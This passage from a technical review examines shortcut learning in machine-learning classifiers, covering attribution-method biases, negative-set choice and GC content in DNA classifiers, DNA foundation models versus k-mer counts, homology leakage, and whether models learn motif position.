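where $\alpha^h_{Ti}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives the token, $x_i$ is the token's vector on entering that layer, and $W^h$ is the matrix the head applies to it. LD, the logit difference, is how far the result favours "negative" over "positive". If a head gives "Sandler" an attention weight of 0.6 and the name's vector favours "negative" by 5, that head adds 3 to the name's score.

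Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with two established methods, LIME and integrated gradients. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. HTA and LIME were about equally good at ranking inserted names above random ones, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA separated the two groups of names by a wider margin and needed one run of the model per review, while LIME needed at least a thousand.

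Switching off the label heads removed most of the shortcut's effect:

| Review | Name | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | "bad" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | "good" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average drop caused by a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, with almost no loss on the original reviews. The classifier still did 11 points worse on negative reviews with the "good" actor than on the same reviews with their original names. The method may also work less well on subtler cues. When the names were rarer in training, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer clearly distinguished the inserted names from random ones.

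### Biases in the explanations

HTA, LIME and integrated gradients are *attribution methods*, which score how much each token contributed to a prediction. They are a natural way to look for shortcuts, but they can themselves favor particular words and positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) showed this in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They trained BERT and its 2024 successor, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. For each of ten training runs, they recorded which token each of six methods ranked highest in 1,000 test sequences.

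Without bias, the top-ranked tokens should be spread evenly over positions and token types. The table shows how far three of the methods are from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, for sequences of full stops and commas. The vanilla gradient measures the output's sensitivity only at the actual input.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
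|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

For ModernBERT, the vanilla gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, so anyone using it to look for shortcuts could have concluded that the model relied on the first token. Across the three artificial datasets, ModernBERT tended to show less positional bias than BERT but more lexical bias.

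Some of this bias may come from the networks themselves, which can develop arbitrary preferences while fitting random labels. But the methods gave different results for the same trained networks, so the networks cannot be the only source.

The problem also appeared when the models had to tell whether a text described causes and effects, a task they had learned almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same class, and the researchers used all six orders, so no position should have stood out. BERT's attributions still leaned slightly towards the last sentence. Integrated gradients on ModernBERT sometimes ranked punctuation or words like "the" highest, although the texts contained plain causal verbs.

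Two common checks on attributions did not expose the bias in the random-label experiment. They measure how the prediction changes when one keeps only the top-ranked token or removes it, and both gave values near zero for every method. Comparing methods was more useful, because in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it favoured was also the furthest from an even spread.

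An attribution is therefore better for suggesting a shortcut than for proving one. Running the same method on a model trained with random labels would show which words and positions the method tends to score highly regardless. Editing the suspected word, as in *UNMASK*, tests whether the prediction depends on it. HTA was not among the six methods, but Eshuijs and colleagues describe a similar risk for it. If a model processes a sentence properly and gathers the result at the closing full stop, HTA could give the full stop the highest score.

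## Do DNA classifiers recognise function or base composition?

Crowd workers wrote SNLI examples for every label, but genomics experiments such as ChIP-seq usually supply only positives, so researchers have to choose the negatives themselves. Poorly chosen negatives can differ from the positives in base composition, which gives the classifier a shortcut, as GC content did in the toy dataset.

### Two ways to make negatives

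Negatives from other parts of the genome, usually with matched GC content, resemble the sequences that the classifier will have to reject in practice, but some may be unrecognised positives. *RNAMunin* (2025), a program that searches for non-coding RNA (RNA that does not encode a protein), trains on randomised negatives instead, because real sequences next to the known RNAs might have included undiscovered ones. Its developers acknowledge that randomised sequences do not represent what the program will have to classify.

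The other common method is to shuffle the positives while preserving their k-mer counts. With k = 1, the shuffle preserves only the number of each letter, while k = 2 also preserves the number of each pair of adjacent letters. A k = 2 shuffle can turn GCCAGATACGGC, from the toy dataset, into GAGGCCATACGC. Both strings contain the same eleven pairs, but only the first contains GATA. With k = 4, every shuffle would still contain GATA, so the negatives would have the motif too. However, a low k also breaks up patterns that all natural DNA shares, which makes the negatives recognisable as artificial.

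Methods for choosing negatives vary even within GUE, a widely used collection of DNA tasks. According to *MergeDNA* (2025), GUE uses GC-matched windows of the genome as negatives for protein binding, and random genomic positions for chemical marks on yeast DNA's packaging proteins. For splice sites, where cells cut and join RNA, it adds difficult negatives until the scores level off. A gap between a model's scores on two of these tasks may therefore partly reflect how the negatives were chosen.

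### Real and shuffled negatives compared

*The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions* (Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher, 2020) tested both methods on open chromatin, the parts of the genome that proteins can access. These regions often contain promoters or enhancers (sequences that increase a gene's activity). The positive examples were 300-letter sequences from seven datasets covering five human cell lines.

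For each dataset, the researchers made ten negative sets. Three came from the genome, with GC content allowed to differ by up to 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, and seven came from shuffling with k from 1 to 7. They trained two convolutional networks and a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The SVM compared sequences by the ten-letter patterns they shared, ignoring four letters in each. They tested the classifiers on sequences from chromosome 8, which they had left out of training.

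The table shows the SVM's mean AUROC on the first task, telling open regions from negatives. The shuffles preserved pairs of letters.

| Negatives in training | Tested against shuffled negatives | Tested against real negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Real | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The SVM trained on shuffled sequences would have scored higher, 0.96 to 0.90, on a standard test with the same kind of negatives as in training. Yet it was much worse at separating open regions from the rest of the genome.

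To find out why, Krützfeldt and colleagues looked up how common each 8-mer is in the human genome. Shuffled negatives contained rarer 8-mers than the positives, so a classifier could learn that rare strings indicate a negative. Real negatives contained more common 8-mers than the positives, so the cue is reversed, which could explain much of the fall to 0.64. The first layer of the convolutional networks showed a weaker version of the same pattern, as training on real negatives produced filters for more common strings.

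Preserving longer strings made the negatives more natural but also left more motifs in them. With k = 7, the shuffles averaged 46 known motifs per sequence, against 47 in the positives. For one lung cancer cell line, an SVM trained with k = 7 shuffles found 60% of the open regions in the test set, compared with 90% when trained with k = 2 shuffles and 84% when trained with real negatives.

The first task requires little information specific to a cell type, even with real negatives. SVMs trained on one cell line with shuffled negatives found roughly 80% to 90% of the open regions in the others, although any two lines shared at most about a third of their regions. The second task therefore used regions open only in HeLa cells as positives and regions open only in other lines as negatives. Both classes were real regulatory DNA, so models could not separate them by detecting artificial sequences.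 All models did poorly, but the convolutional networks trained on real negatives had an AUROC almost 7 points higher than those trained on shuffles.

The third task compared the ranking of the models' scores with the ranking of about 2,200 candidate enhancers by how strongly they activated a gene in liver cancer cells. An earlier SVM had a rank correlation of 0.28, and the best new models reached about 0.30. Models trained with real negatives again clearly outperformed those trained with shuffles, although a correlation of 0.30 leaves most of the variation in activity unexplained.

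### GC content as artefact and signal

On the enhancer task, the loosest GC matching worked best, apparently because GC content itself predicts enhancer activity. An earlier analysis of the same measurements found a rank correlation of 0.24 between activity and a simple measure of GC content, not far below what the trained models achieved.

Krützfeldt and colleagues then found that even their strictest setting supplied too few GC-rich negatives to match the GC-rich positives. The software had to find a match for at least 80% of the positives, and it probably failed most often for the GC-rich ones, which have fewer candidate matches in the genome. A classifier trained on these imperfectly matched data could still perform better by using GC content.

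One recommendation is to match the whole distribution of GC content more closely between positives and negatives. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) does this for proteins that regulate genes by binding to DNA. It divides the positives into bins of GC content 0.02 wide and draws sequences from the genome until every bin has enough negatives. This succeeded for all 262 proteins tested. The paper also notes that researchers rarely report their matching rule, which makes it hard to tell how much of the GC difference remains in a published dataset.

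Complete matching also has a drawback, because it removes real signal along with an artefact. Laboratory methods recover GC-rich DNA more easily, so part of the difference in GC content between open and closed regions is an artefact. But many active promoters do lie in GC-rich stretches of the genome. Krützfeldt and colleagues argue for a balance between removing the artefact and keeping the signal.

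### Bacterial promoters and random DNA

González, Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Negative dataset selection impacts machine learning-based predictors for multiple bacterial species promoters*, examined a case where GC content differs between positives and negatives for a biological reason. Bacterial promoters contain motifs rich in A and T, while many promoter classifiers are trained with pieces of genes as negatives. They collected 65,647 promoters, each 81 bases long, from ten species. Coding sequences averaged 5 percentage points more GC than the promoters, with a gap of 11 points in one species and 3 in another.

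DNABERT, a transformer pretrained on human DNA, showed signs of using the difference in GC content when it was trained on these negatives. In the species with the lowest GC content, it found 97% of the promoters but correctly rejected only 75% of the coding sequences. In some GC-rich species it was better at rejecting coding sequences than at finding promoters. The promoters it missed in *Bradyrhizobium japonicum* had a median GC content of 64%, almost the same as the 65% of the coding sequences it rejected. GC content does not explain all of its errors, however, because it also missed more than 30% of the promoters in *E. coli*, whose promoters are not especially GC-rich.

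As a remedy, González and colleagues generated random sequences as negatives, with the same distribution of GC content as each species' promoters. Scores rose sharply for every model they trained. The table gives the MCC on data with the same kind of negatives as in training.

| Model | Coding negatives | Random negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional network | 0.59 | 0.87 |
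| DNABERT | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 0.64 | 0.89 |

They then moved an 81-letter window along real DNA around ten promoters, covering 5,000 letters on each side. DNABERT trained on coding negatives detected most of the promoters but gave many false alarms. DNABERT trained on random negatives gave a promoter probability of about 1 almost everywhere. It had apparently learned to distinguish real DNA from random letters, which is why its test scores were so high.

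González and colleagues conclude that GC-balanced data can help promoter classifiers generalise across species. Their scan of real DNA is strong evidence against using random sequences for this purpose. The scan does not refute their claim that coding negatives create a GC cue, but the random sequences replaced that cue with a stronger one, and the resulting detector was not useful. They did not test GC-matched real sequences, which would have avoided both cues.

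### DNA foundation models against 6-mer counts

Shuffled or random negatives are one source of compositional cues, but even real negatives can differ from positives in how often short strings occur. To test how much these differences matter, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, compared five DNA foundation models with simple counts of such strings. These models are networks pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled DNA, for example by predicting missing letters.

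The comparison covered 57 classification datasets, including promoters, enhancers, splice sites and protein binding. The researchers represented each sequence first as an embedding, the average of the vectors in the model's last layer, and then as the frequencies of all 4,096 possible 6-mers. They gave each representation to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. In a further experiment, they gave the forest both representations together.

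| Model | Datasets where counts beat the embedding | Mean change in MCC from adding the embedding to the counts | Datasets improved by adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 | +0.072 | 46 |
| Caduceus | 26 | +0.022 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.016 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.034 | 18 |
| Evo2 | 52 | −0.075 | 8 |

For three of the five models, the counts alone usually performed best, and adding the embedding lowered the average score. More pretraining data did not guarantee a better result. The Evo2 version tested has a billion parameters and was trained on about 8.8 trillion letters, while HyenaDNA has 1.6 million parameters and was trained only on the human genome.

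Even counts of 4-mers, only 256 numbers per sequence, beat HyenaDNA on 48 datasets and DNABERT-2 on 52. NTv3 did best on tasks where the arrangement of a sequence matters. It beat all three of the 4-mer, 5-mer and 6-mer baselines on every splice-site dataset and 83% of the promoter datasets, but on none of the virus datasets.

An embedding can contain useful information and still have a negative number in the table. At each branch, a random forest considers only a random selection of its inputs, so hundreds of weak inputs can keep it from considering the informative 6-mers. Civale and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between embeddings and counts with a linear classifier and a small neural network. NTv3's embeddings alone still beat the counts, by 0.096 and 0.069 respectively, while Evo2's fell short by 0.26 with both classifiers. The random forest alone does not explain the ranking.

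Tasks solved by 6-mer counts can still involve function. Many motifs, such as GATA, are short enough for a 6-mer to contain all or most of them, so the counts can register the core feature itself. However, the comparison shows that high accuracy on such a dataset is not evidence that a model has learned anything beyond short strings.

### Shuffling without changing any 6-mer count

Civale and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings carry useful information about longer-range order. They shuffled each sequence while keeping the count of every 6-mer the same. Such a shuffle swaps stretches of DNA that lie between repeats of the same five-letter string. If TACGA occurs three times, for example, the stretch between the first and second occurrences can swap with the stretch between the second and third. This preserves even the 6-mers that cross the boundaries of the swapped stretches.

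The researchers first trained a linear classifier on the original sequences and tested it on shuffled ones. Some of the drop in performance could have come from unfamiliar embeddings, so they then retrained the classifier on shuffled sequences.

| Model | Fall in MCC, original classifier | Fall in MCC, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

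The shuffle would not affect a classifier that used only 6-mer counts, because it leaves those counts unchanged. NTv3 performed worse on 53 of the 57 datasets even after retraining, which is good evidence that it captures some useful information about order. These losses may understate the effect, because the shuffle left sequences with too few repeats unchanged. The shuffle changes both a motif's position and its distance from other motifs, so it does not show whether NTv3 represents where a motif belongs.

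HyenaDNA also lost accuracy on shuffled sequences, but adding its embedding to the counts usually made the forest worse, so sensitivity to order was not enough to make an embedding useful. Evo2's embeddings were the least useful, even though they were the least predictable from composition. A linear formula based on 6-mer frequencies explained a median of 17% of the variation in Evo2's embeddings, compared with 51% in NTv3's and 75% in HyenaDNA's.

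All of these results come from frozen embeddings, meaning that the researchers did not fine-tune the foundation models on the tasks. Fine-tuning might bring out information that averaging the last layer loses. Taking the maximum in each dimension instead of the mean raised Evo2's average MCC from 0.245 to 0.295, which was still low. The researchers also used the benchmark's existing training and test sets instead of creating new splits that kept chromosomes apart, so overlapping or closely related sequences may have raised some scores.

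### General language models and raw DNA

General language models were not trained on these datasets, but they can still rely on what they learned about composition elsewhere. *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 5,200 questions about raw DNA sequences. The models, all released in 2025 and since superseded, included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini did best, scoring 66% on yes-or-no questions and 61% on four-option questions.

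The model answered 79% of yes-or-no questions correctly when asked whether a sequence came from a virus, a bacterium or an organism with more complex cells. On splice-site questions it scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, and no other model exceeded 54.4%. The splice-site negatives included shuffles that preserved pairs of letters, so GC content could not help identify those shuffles. These results are consistent with the model relying on composition, though the splice-site questions may also be harder for other reasons.

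Long and colleagues examined 200 of Gemini's mistakes and attributed 32% to over-reliance on base composition. In one case, the model classified a viral sequence as bacterial because it estimated the GC content at over 70%. They attributed another 47% to applying general rules about motifs or repeated elements too broadly, 13% to inventing strings that were not in the sequence, and 8% to treating a shuffled sequence as real.

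The 32% figure is weaker evidence of a spontaneous shortcut than it may seem. Every model's instructions recommended looking at GC content and k-mers, so the experiment does not show how much the models would have relied on them unprompted. The classification of mistakes also relied on the model's written explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answers. Because the sample contained only mistakes, it cannot show how often GC content led to the right answer.

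### Relatives in the test set

Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, note that models which predict gene regulation from DNA do well on held-out parts of the genome but generalise inconsistently to genetic variants and other cell types. Held-out scores can be too optimistic partly because many sequences in a genome are homologous, meaning they descend from the same ancestral sequence. If the split puts one copy in the training set and another in the test set, it creates a dataset artefact that lets a model answer correctly by memorising the training copy.

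*Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* found that the accuracy of models predicting human gene expression varied with how similar the test sequences were to the training sequences. *Refnd* (2026) reports correlations between predicted and measured values for a related problem, predicting a property of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids.

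| Test peptides | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All, random split | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Closest training peptide at least 80% identical | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Closest training peptide at most 50% identical | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Split that separates families | about 0.51 | about 0.51 |

The neural network's advantage disappeared when related peptides could no longer appear in both the training and test sets. Leakage can therefore affect the ranking of models as well as their scores.

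Overlapping sequences cause an even more direct form of leakage. In *Same Model, Better Performance*, Greco and Rawlik (2025) examined BEND, another DNA benchmark. One BEND task concerns DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. In this task, 37% of neighbouring examples overlap, typically sharing 90% of their letters, so a random split would put near-copies of many training sequences in the test set. BEND splits this task by genomic order, but it splits its enhancer task randomly, and about 3% of neighbouring examples in that task overlap.

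Putting whole chromosomes in the test set prevents direct overlap with the training set but not homology, because related sequences can lie on different chromosomes. *mRNABench* therefore also offers splits that group sequences by k-mer frequencies or keep genes with a common ancestor together. For DNA, hashFrag uses BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, to find similar sequences and keep them from being split between the training and test sets.

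Some leakage checks are too weak to detect the problem. *Rethinking Genomic Modeling Through Optical Character Recognition* (2026) counts a test sequence as leaked only if the whole sequence appears in the training data. The reason given is that unrelated parts of the genome often share short strings, which is true. But some of the test sequences are 450,000 letters long, and changing one letter would prevent a match.

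Homology does not always affect performance much. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) used hashFrag to reduce the similarity between training and test sequences in yeast data, but its model's performance barely changed. Having enough positive examples mattered more.

Relatedness between species can also produce a compositional cue. *Evaluating Sequence Foundation Models for Insect Olfactory Gene Discovery* warns that a DNA model may learn which three-letter codons a group of species tends to use instead of what distinguishes one gene family from another. Such a model could score well on a random split but fail on a newly sequenced species.

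### Predicting traits from kinship

Plant breeders face a similar problem when they predict traits such as yield from genetic markers, places in the genome where individuals often differ. Ubbens, Parkin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural networks for genomic prediction do not estimate marker effects*, suspected that neural networks rely on kinship instead of learning how particular markers affect a trait, alone or in combination. Kinship can be used for prediction because relatives share long stretches of DNA and tend to have similar traits.

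Researchers built a network whose input did not include the plants' marker values. For each pair of plants, it received a 1 at every marker where they matched and a 0 elsewhere, along with the known trait of one of them. It predicted the other plant's trait, and the researchers averaged its predictions over all the plants in the training set. On two lentil datasets, one of wheat and one of the oilseed *Brassica carinata*, this network did not do significantly worse than the same kind of network with full access to the markers. Simple linear models did about as well.

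Although this task is regression rather than classification, the result has the same limit as other tests with partial input, because the ordinary network may still have used the marker values. The restricted network's input also showed where the matches were, so the network could have given more weight to matches near an important gene rather than only estimating overall kinship.

Kinship is useful for prediction when a breeder wants to rank plants from the same population, as in these experiments. It should become less useful as the plants become more distantly related to those in the training set. Ubbens and colleagues did not test their networks on unrelated populations, which would have shown how much of the accuracy depended on kinship.

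## Do DNA models know where a signal must sit?

In the toy dataset, GATA had the same meaning wherever it occurred, so a rule based on its position was a shortcut. But many real signals work only in the right position. For these, position is part of the core feature, and a model that ignores it will make mistakes.

### A promoter and its parts

In the bacterium *E. coli*, the enzyme that copies genes recognises the standard type of promoter by two short motifs, the −35 box (ideally TTGACA) and the −10 box (ideally TATAAT). They are named after their approximate distance from the first copied letter. The gap between them has to be about 16 to 18 letters.

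A promoter with a weakened −10 box can still work if other elements compensate. One is the UP element, a stretch of about nine letters, mostly A, upstream of the −35 box, where another part of the enzyme touches the DNA. Another is the triplet TGT directly before the −10 box. An UP element in the wrong place does not help, even though the sequence has the same composition.

*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* uses this fact to separate composition from position. Its 650 sequences, each 100 letters long, fall into eight classes, some natural and some synthetic. Four of the synthetic classes matter most here. Positions start at 0, and a dash means random background.

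| Class | 15–23 | 30–35 | 40–48 | 50–52 | 53–58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | – | TTGACA | – | – | TATAAT |
| Broken | – | TTGACA | – | – | TGTAAT |
| Compensated | UP element | TTGACA | – | TGT | TGTAAT |
| Misplaced | – | TTGACA | UP element | TGT | TGTAAT |

The test covers five DNA foundation models, also called DNA language models. These models predict DNA letters, so they can give each sequence a likelihood, a measure of how probable the sequence is under the model. The *compensation score* is the share of comparisons in which a compensated sequence gets a higher likelihood than a broken one. The *placement score* is the share in which a compensated sequence gets a higher likelihood than a misplaced one. A model that responds only to composition should have a high compensation score and a placement score of about 0.5.

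| Model or rule | Compensation score | Placement score | Correlation of likelihood with AT content |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Evo2-1B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 0.54 | 0.40 | – |
| GROVER | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| Caduceus | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Scoring rule with positions | 1.00 | 0.98 | – |
| Same rule without positions | 0.63 | 0.56 | – |

None of the five models clearly preferred the correctly placed element. Only HyenaDNA's compensation score was significantly above chance, and composition seems to explain it. When the researchers replaced the UP element with random letters of the same AT content, the score barely changed, at 0.62. When the replacement was only 56% A and T, the score fell to 0.54.

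The scoring rule has about 100 parameters. It gives points for how well the two boxes match their ideal sequences, 2 points if at least 70% of the letters at positions 15 to 23 are A or T, and 1.5 points for TGT at positions 50 to 52. It subtracts points if the gap between the boxes differs from 17. A version without positions counts the same elements anywhere in the sequence, and its scores fall close to HyenaDNA's.

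### Did the models recognise the promoter at all?

All five models gave the intact synthetic promoters a slightly lower average likelihood than the broken ones, so they apparently did not recognise the ideal −10 box in these sequences. There is no reason to expect a model that does not recognise a promoter to favour one position for the UP element over another. The placement scores are therefore weaker evidence about how the models treat position than they seem.

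The training data may explain this. HyenaDNA learned from the human genome, which lacks this type of promoter. The Nucleotide Transformer version in the test has "human-ref" in its name. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* describes GROVER as a bacterial model, but the GROVER paper it cites is about the human genome. Evo2-1B is the fairest case because its training data included bacteria. It gave intact natural promoters a higher average likelihood than natural promoters with a weak box, but its placement score was only 0.46.

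The differences are also small compared with the noise. There were only 50 misplaced sequences, so random guessing could easily score anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. In a separate experiment, Evo2-1B and Caduceus gave sequences a higher average likelihood when the UP element was far downstream than when it was in the correct place, by 0.55 and 0.75 units respectively. Each average covered 30 sequences, and HyenaDNA's likelihoods varied by about 4 units among sequences with the same layout. If the other two models' likelihoods vary as much, these differences could be due to chance.

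The paper's headline claim that composition matters 46 times as much as position applies only to HyenaDNA. Raising the AT content of the whole background from 30% to 80% changed the log-likelihood by 21 units, while moving one nine-letter element changed it by 0.46. Removing the element changed it by 3.7 units, so a fairer comparison is that the element's presence matters 8 times as much as its position.

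The claim that larger models have a stronger compositional bias is weaker still. It rests mainly on likelihood correlating more strongly with AT content in Evo2-1B than in the much smaller HyenaDNA, but the two models also differ in design and training data. A correlation measures how consistently likelihood follows AT content, not how much it changes. Over the same range of AT content, likelihood rose less in Evo2-1B (16 units) than in HyenaDNA (21) or Caduceus (24).

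The scoring rule does well because its designers specified where the elements must sit. A variant without fixed positions scored 1.00 and 0.92, but it still required the UP element to lie upstream of the −35 box, which is what the test measures. These results prove that the sequences contain enough information to solve the task, but not that a network could learn the solution from genomes.

### Order and spacing in other models

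Likelihood is also an indirect measure of what a model has learned. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, instead changed one letter at a time and measured how the model's predictions for every other letter shifted. For example, if changing one letter lowers the probability of a G elsewhere from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds of G fall from 9:1 to 1:1, and the model has linked the two positions.

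Their main models, trained on DNA upstream of genes, linked elements that work together. In a fruit fly promoter, the model linked two motifs that help start the copying of the gene. In yeast, it linked the two ends of introns, the stretches that cells cut out of RNA. An intron ends in AG, and the link from its start to the true end was stronger than the link to other AGs inside the intron. It was also stronger than links between random letters the same distance apart, so neither the letters nor the distance alone explains it. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports similar links in another model between protein binding sites, coding regions and splice sites.

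Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also compared their measure with likelihood on 8,635 single-letter changes in nine human promoters. The total influence of a change on the model's other predictions tracked its measured effect on gene activity better than the likelihood of the changed letter did. A model can contain information about function that its likelihoods mostly don't reflect. Training data also mattered. Models trained only on the human genome failed to learn the structure of human transfer RNAs, while models trained on many species learned at least part of it.

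A test of larger rearrangements gives a more mixed result. In *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025) started with artificial genes made of a promoter, a coding sequence and other parts, arranged in a working order. They moved one part to a place where the gene could no longer work. The parts stayed the same, so a drop in likelihood could not come from a change in AT content. A model passed the test for a given rearrangement if it gave the rearranged genes a significantly lower average likelihood than the originals.

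Nine of the 12 models passed fewer than half of the rearrangements on at least one of five datasets, but Evo2-7B and GENERanno did well on all five. At least some current models are therefore sensitive to the order of parts. The standard for passing was lenient, because with about 1,500 genes in each dataset, even a small average drop was statistically significant. GENERanno has about one-fourteenth as many parameters as Evo2-7B, and larger models did not consistently do better in the four model families that Jiang and colleagues compared.

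Nearly all the models did worse when the original gene had a low likelihood. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models match patterns from natural genomes and do not understand how genes work. The result also suggests that the promoter test, which places motifs in mostly random DNA, tests models where they are weakest.

Focused training seems to help with bacterial promoters. Coppens and Ledesma-Amaro (2026) trained *PromoterAtlas*, a transformer with only 1.8 million parameters, on 9 million sequences from upstream of bacterial genes. It learned to recognise the −35 and −10 boxes without labels. Its first layers grouped promoters mainly by the GC content of the species, while its deeper layers grouped many of them by type, so relying on composition in the first layers did not prevent the network from learning more specific features. Its representations predicted promoter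 activity better than those of Evo2-7B on four datasets. These results do not test spacing directly, since a model could recognise each box without representing the distance between them.

The training objective may matter as well. Dufault, Xu and Moses (2026), in *C3P*, trained a model to match bacterial promoters with the proteins whose production they control. They tested it on *E. coli* by predicting that each gene has the same regulator as the gene with the most similar promoter representation. The average precision over 102 groups of genes was 0.21, compared with 0.04 for Evo2-7B. gLM2 scored 0.05, yet they cite evidence that it had learned the boundaries of the two boxes in an *E. coli* promoter, so a model can locate a motif without representing its function well.

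Together, this evidence contradicts the view that DNA language models learn only composition. It is still uncertain whether the large general models have learned a constraint as precise as the 17-letter gap.

### Windows centred on the signal

The opposite mistake is to learn a position that has no function, like the centre rule in the toy dataset, which worked only because every motif was in the middle.

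Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Deep learning predicts the impact of regulatory variants on cell-type-specific enhancers*, using enhancers from four types of brain cell. Their positives were 1,000-letter windows centred on an enhancer, and their negatives had matched GC content. To vary the position, they made ten copies of each sequence, moving the window by 100 letters each time. Every copy still contained the core of the enhancer.

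They trained models with and without these shifts, then tested both on windows in which the enhancer was equally often in every part. Importance scores for single letters should therefore have been spread evenly across the window, but in the models trained without shifts they were "slightly concentrated" near the centre. Kamp and colleagues found that such scores can have positional biases of their own, but these are unlikely to explain a difference between models examined with the same method. The result is good evidence that training on centred windows gives models a positional preference, though apparently a mild one here.

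Zheng and colleagues reintroduced some of this information in the final model by adding an input that gives each letter's distance from the centre of the enhancer. This raised the average AUROC by 0.050, to 0.966. If the negatives have equivalent coordinates, this input alone cannot reveal the label, but it indicates which part of the window is relevant. Someone searching new DNA for enhancers would not know where their centres are, so the model might do worse there.

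Shifting works differently when the model predicts a position. APARENT2 (Linder, Koplik and colleagues, 2022, *Deciphering the impact of genetic variation on human polyadenylation using APARENT2*) predicts where a cell will cut an RNA molecule before adding a tail to it. The cut usually comes shortly after a six-letter signal such as AATAAA. In the training data, this signal always started at the same position, so a network could have learned to predict the same cutting sites wherever the signal was.

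Linder and colleagues therefore shifted each sequence and its measured cutting sites together by up to 15 letters in either direction during training, so the network had to move its prediction along with the signal. They report that this improved predictions when several nearby signals competed, but give no separate figure for the improvement.

Moving a whole window in this way preserves the spacing that matters for function and changes only the position relative to the window's edge. The distance between AATAAA and the cut stays the same, as would the 17 letters between the boxes of a promoter. In the promoter test, by contrast, the researchers moved one element relative to the others.

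Shifting training sequences can make a very large difference when data are scarce, as Bisarad, Kelbauskas and colleagues (2024) found for proteins in *Predicting monoclonal antibody binding sequences from a sparse sampling*. They trained networks to predict how strongly eight antibodies bind to short chains of amino acids, then ranked each antibody's known target among a million random chains. Their fully connected networks had separate weights for every position, so what a network learned about a motif in one position did not automatically apply elsewhere. The researchers added copies of each training sequence so that it appeared in six positions. The table gives the target's average rank for four of the antibodies, where 1 is best.

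| Antibody | No shifts | Shifts | Shifts, composition removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ab8 | 720,000 | 16 | 7.9 |
| Ab1 | 580 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 4C1 | 120 | 12 | 15 |
| 9E10.3 | 160 | 2,400 | 79 |

For the last column, Bisarad and colleagues first predicted binding from amino acid counts alone, subtracted that prediction, and trained the network on what was left. This changed little for most antibodies but reversed the harm from shifting for 9E10.3. Shifting may have caused that harm by making composition the easier cue. The success with Ab8 is fragile, because the model failed after the researchers removed the seven training sequences most similar to the target.

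### When position is the cause

The distance from the edge of a sequence sometimes does matter. In *Predicting sequence-specific amplification efficiency in multi-template PCR with deep learning*, Gimpel, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied PCR, a method that copies DNA in repeated cycles. They made 12,000 random sequences of 108 letters, each between two fixed pieces of DNA called adapters, where copying begins. Over 90 cycles, about 2% of the sequences were copied so poorly that many disappeared from the sample. The same happened in a second set of 12,000 sequences, all with a GC content of 50%.

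The researchers trained classifiers to identify the worst 2%. A logistic regression on GC content and letter frequencies did little better than guessing, and a model using 4-mers and their positions did slightly better than that. A convolutional network with an added position encoding reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the first set and 0.87 on the second, and its performance depended strongly on the encoding. Someone used to seeing position as a shortcut might have suspected an artefact and removed the encoding.

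An analysis of the network pointed to motifs containing CGTG, which were unusually common at the start of the poorly copied sequences. These motifs can pair with part of the neighbouring adapter. The strand then folds back on itself and the enzyme starts copying from the fold, which blocks normal copying. The fold is less stable when the motif is further from the adapter, which explains why position matters.

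Gimpel and colleagues tested this by inserting ten motifs into 40 random sequences, each at five positions: at either end, five letters from either end, and in the middle. Motifs containing CGTG reduced copying efficiency most at or near the ends. Placing TCGTGT directly after the first adapter lowered efficiency by 4.8% on average, enough to halve a sequence's share of the sample about every 14 cycles. In another experiment, primers designed to prevent the fold raised one poorly copied sequence's efficiency from 68% to 81%. These interventions are much stronger evidence that position affects copying than the classifier's accuracy alone.

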